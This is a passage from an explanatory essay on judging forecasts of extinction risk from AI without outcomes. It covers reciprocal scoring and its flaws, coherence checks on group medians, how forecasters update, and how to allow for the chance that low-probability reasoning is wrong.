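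The argument for reciprocal scoring comes from game theory. If the other team studies a question carefully and gives its best guesses, the best way to predict those guesses is to study the question carefully too. Honest effort is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But there are other equilibria, such as everyone agreeing in advance to say 1%, or everyone guessing lazily and expecting the others to do the same. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make collusion and low effort impractical or unattractive.

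They also recommend using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary scoring. Forecasters answering a question that will take years to settle would also predict the other team's answer. Once the question was settled, the organisers could check whether the people who predicted the other team's answer well had also answered the question well.

The evidence comes from two experiments by Karger and other researchers, described in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). In one, people were randomly assigned to be rewarded for accuracy, to be rewarded for predicting what a separate group of superforecasters would say, or to answer without either incentive. Those predicting the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with neither incentive. They were slightly, but not statistically significantly, less accurate than those rewarded for accuracy, and they spent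 as much time and consulted as many sources. However, the superforecasters were not trying to predict the participants, so the experiment tested the value of a skilled group as a stand-in for the truth more than it tested two teams predicting each other.

The other experiment did use two teams of experienced forecasters, who predicted each other's forecasts of how policies against COVID-19 would affect deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, accept that in such settings reciprocal scoring gave forecasts as good as those from traditional methods. The policy test is less conclusive than it sounds, because measuring a policy's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. Agreement between the teams is encouraging, but both could be wrong in the same way.

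The main objection to using the method on extinction is that it can reward forecasters for repeating a shared error. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 0.1%, but nearly every skilled forecaster has read the same mistaken article and says 1%. Fay has found the mistake. If the organisers pay her for predicting the other team's median, she does best by saying 1%, even though she knows it is wrong. If both teams say 1%, both get perfect scores.

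Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the defence of reciprocal scoring rests on two assumptions that fail for extinction from AI. The first is that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt because so little evidence bears on the question. The second is that forecasters have no easier way to predict one another than to look for the truth, but anyone in a future tournament could copy the XPT's medians, which are now public.

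Shared views may also explain why the XPT participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. People who hold the common view can more easily guess what others think, whether or not that view is true.

Karger and colleagues say that measures based on other people's judgments deserve trust only if they are validated statistically, for example by predicting real outcomes. At present, only the measure based on agreement favours the lower estimates, because accuracy on the XPT's settled questions showed no link to estimates of long-run risk.

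Asking forecasters to predict the opposing side's answers would test whether they understand the view they reject. A skeptic, for example, would have to state the concerned group's median and reasons. In the project on concerned and skeptical forecasters, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, yet their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. Understanding the other side therefore does not settle who is right, but failing this test would give readers a reason to distrust a forecaster's rejection of the other view.

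### What readers can check without outcomes

We can find some faults in an estimate without knowing the outcome. The most basic is incoherence, where a person's probabilities contradict one another. For example, someone who puts extinction from AI at 3% can't consistently put extinction from all causes at 2%.

This check works on individuals but can mislead when people apply it to a group's medians. The superforecasters' XPT medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and non-human causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes. Other causes may account for part of the difference, but medians need not add up even if every person's estimates do. Suppose one person puts the risk from AI at 1% and every other risk at zero, a second does the same for nuclear war, and a third puts every risk at zero. The median for each danger is zero, but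 the median total is 1%.

In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), participants took a range of cognitive tests, including tests of coherence and of updating by Bayes' rule, and each made forecasts on 15 questions. Research like this can show whether coherent people are more accurate on ordinary questions, but we can't use coherence to choose between two people who are both coherent.

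Readers can also watch how forecasters change their minds. Karger and colleagues expect the most useful contributors on existential risk to be people who update quickly over short periods, rather than those who see decades ahead. Participants in the institute's projects have already said how particular events would change their estimates, so anyone can compare those statements with what they do in 2030. Suppose a skeptic said that METR's finding would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If the finding comes and she stays at 0.1%, she should explain why. A record of keeping such commitments would show that her estimate depends on the reasons she gives, though not that the estimate is right.

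The direction of past changes is also informative. A coherent forecaster should not be able to predict which way her own estimate will move, because if she could, she should already have changed it. In the institute's project, six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. They may have started too high, or they may all have been responding to the same surprising news. Three of the six did cite the response to AI from governments and the public.

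Written explanations give readers more to judge than a number does. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses an AI model to score forecasters' explanations on 60 patterns, giving each 0, 1 or 2 depending on how clearly the text shows it. One pattern is "grit", meaning persistence with a difficult task or under extreme uncertainty. Such a system could score the XPT's millions of words of explanation. But the example in the scoring instructions is a geopolitical question about talks with North Korea. Even if some pattern is associated with accuracy on such questions, we would still not know whether it is associated with accuracy on extinction questions. And if the XPT's explanations about AI are as speculative as Narayanan and Kapoor think, a well-written one might show only that the forecaster has good habits when speculating.

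Readers can use explanations more directly by checking them for factual mistakes, missing steps and claims the writer could not know to be true. This requires knowledge of the subject, so it can't replace a track record for readers without that knowledge, who need one most.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A very low estimate depends on the soundness of the reasoning behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

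P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

An argument usually supplies only the first of these four quantities. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The second part of the formula is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

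One participant in the skeptical group initially estimated a one-in-a-billion chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Such a low estimate makes sense only if the forecaster is almost certain of the reasoning behind it. If there were a 1% chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a 1% risk in that case, the estimate should be at least 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher. By the end of the project, the lowest estimate in the group was one in a million. A reader can therefore reject some extremely low estimates without any track record, unless the forecaster can explain why a mistake is so unlikely.

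The same reasoning is much less useful for telling the XPT's groups apart. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the superforecasters' reasoning about AI is wrong and that, if so, the risk is the experts' 3%. The superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.38% to 0.64%, still less than a quarter of the experts' figure. The experts' reasoning may be wrong too, and allowing for that could lower their estimate.

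Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom, who says that when a risk has a low probability and severe consequences, the chance of error in the first assessment often dominates the final estimate. They accept that forecasters should allow for this error, but point out that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong, or what the risk would be if it were, so forecasters have to guess both numbers. For particle colliders or asteroids, forecasters can use these guesses to adjust a calculation based on well-tested physics. The XPT's participants had no such calculation for extinction from AI, so allowing for error adds a second judgment of the same kind as the first.
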